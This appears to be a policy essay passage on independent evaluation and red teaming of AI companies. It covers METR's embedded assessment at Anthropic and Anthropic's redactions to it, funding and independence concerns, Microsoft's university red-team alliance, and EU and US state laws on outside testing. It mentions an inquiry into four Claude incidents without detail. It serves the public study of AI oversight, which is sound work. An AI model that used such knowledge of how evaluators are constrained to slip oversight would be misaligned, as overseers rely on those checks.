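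According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August, before the October announcement, to 29 October to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. They did the work of two and a half full-time people, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

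METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a measurement rather than an attack, but it tested the terms of access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, had reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. The assessment discloses, however, that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

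METR was allowed to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent deletion because readers know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, though they still can't check it. A second evaluator or a government office could read the full version and publicly confirm that the redactions hide no evidence against METR's findings.

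The table compares the terms of these arrangements, along with those of an alliance that Microsoft has set up with universities.

| Arrangement | Who pays the outsiders | Who decides to publish | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four companies | METR's donors | METR | Each company, for its own non-public information |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR's donors | METR publishes the review, Anthropic the report | Anthropic, for its report |
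| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | METR's donors | METR | Anthropic, for any non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did |
| University labs in Microsoft's alliance | Microsoft, through gifts for the labs' research | Presumably the labs | Microsoft has announced no terms |

### Does it matter who pays?

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens for using the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so unlike most other evaluators, it could probably withstand losing any one company's goodwill.

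Anthropic has made a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture's evaluators will attack models and test their safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it might not want to publish findings that discourage them. Anthropic says independent evaluators must not hold equity in it or depend on it financially, but it is unclear how a partnership of this size will meet the second condition. Anthropic concedes that no standard yet exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

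Outside evaluators can have ties to a company besides money. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

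Gyges wrote this in September, before the announcement that METR's team had started. By then METR had said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't support its conclusion, and in November it disclosed the redactions. METR can clearly criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic agreed to these terms and has tolerated the criticism so far. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

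METR's inquiry into the four Claude incidents will be a harder test, because it concerns a failure by Anthropic, the company hosting the investigators. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a contractual guarantee would be stronger.

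Under its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic is due to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments can support embedded evaluators. The proposal will cover evaluators' funding and access, and how to protect their independence. A government could, for instance, legally require companies to give evaluators access, so that an evaluator wouldn't risk losing it by publishing an unwelcome report. Anthropic would then have less power over METR.

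### Eighteen university labs

In July 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team announced its External Red Team Alliance. The team has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, and it is building a network of specialists who can join its operations when a test needs expertise in an unusual language, region or technical field. Microsoft has one of the longest-established AI red teams, yet it admits that no internal team can cover everything.

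The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to produce anything in particular, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer their research towards its products' needs. Some labs are studying how people could attack AI systems, and others how AI could help defenders. A lab with such a gift has more freedom than a contractor, who has to answer the client's question by the client's deadline. But the lab could still hope for a second gift, and Microsoft hasn't published the amounts.

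Unrestricted funding also makes the labs less of a check on Microsoft. A lab may spend the money on a problem unrelated to Microsoft's products, and nobody at Microsoft has to respond to its findings. The specialists in the second part of the alliance will work on real products, but as part of the company's own operations. Neither group has a stated right to inspect the permanent team's work. The alliance should help Microsoft find more weaknesses, but it gives the public no new way to tell whether Microsoft fixes them.

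### What the law requires

All these arrangements depend on a company's consent. Some laws now limit that choice, though they differ on whether outsiders must take part and whether testing must continue after release.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A company can sign the Code of Practice to help show that it complies. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff unless, for example, the model is no riskier than one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. They also agree to keep monitoring a model after release and to give some outside evaluators free access to it for this purpose. These commitments come closest to a duty of continuing outside testing, but a company can decline to sign and show in another way that it complies.

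California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that hardly uses them would have to disclose this, but would not have to use them more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

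Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits may not include red teaming, because an auditor can compare a company's records with its promises without attacking its systems. An audit could still strengthen a company's own red teaming. If the company has promised in its framework to attack its released products every three months, the auditor can ask for that year's four reports.

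A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That maximum is about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) casts doubt on whether the system is voluntary in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have separately pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

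| Rule | Must testing continue after release? | Must outsiders take part? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (companies choose whether to sign) | Yes, as part of monitoring | Yes, with exceptions | At least 20 business days for most external evaluations |
| California, SB 53 | The company sets out its own approach | No, but it must explain how it uses them | Incident reports within 15 days |
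| New York, RAISE Act | The company sets out its own approach | No yearly independent audit | Incident reports within 72 hours, from 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits continue, but may not involve any attacks | Yes, as auditors | Every year from 2028 |
| US federal framework | No, it concerns access before release | Government testers, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days before release |

A company could comply with all three state laws and still decide for itself who is on its red team and how often the team attacks a product in use. Large European banks have much less freedom, because the law requires them to let outside testers attack their live systems.
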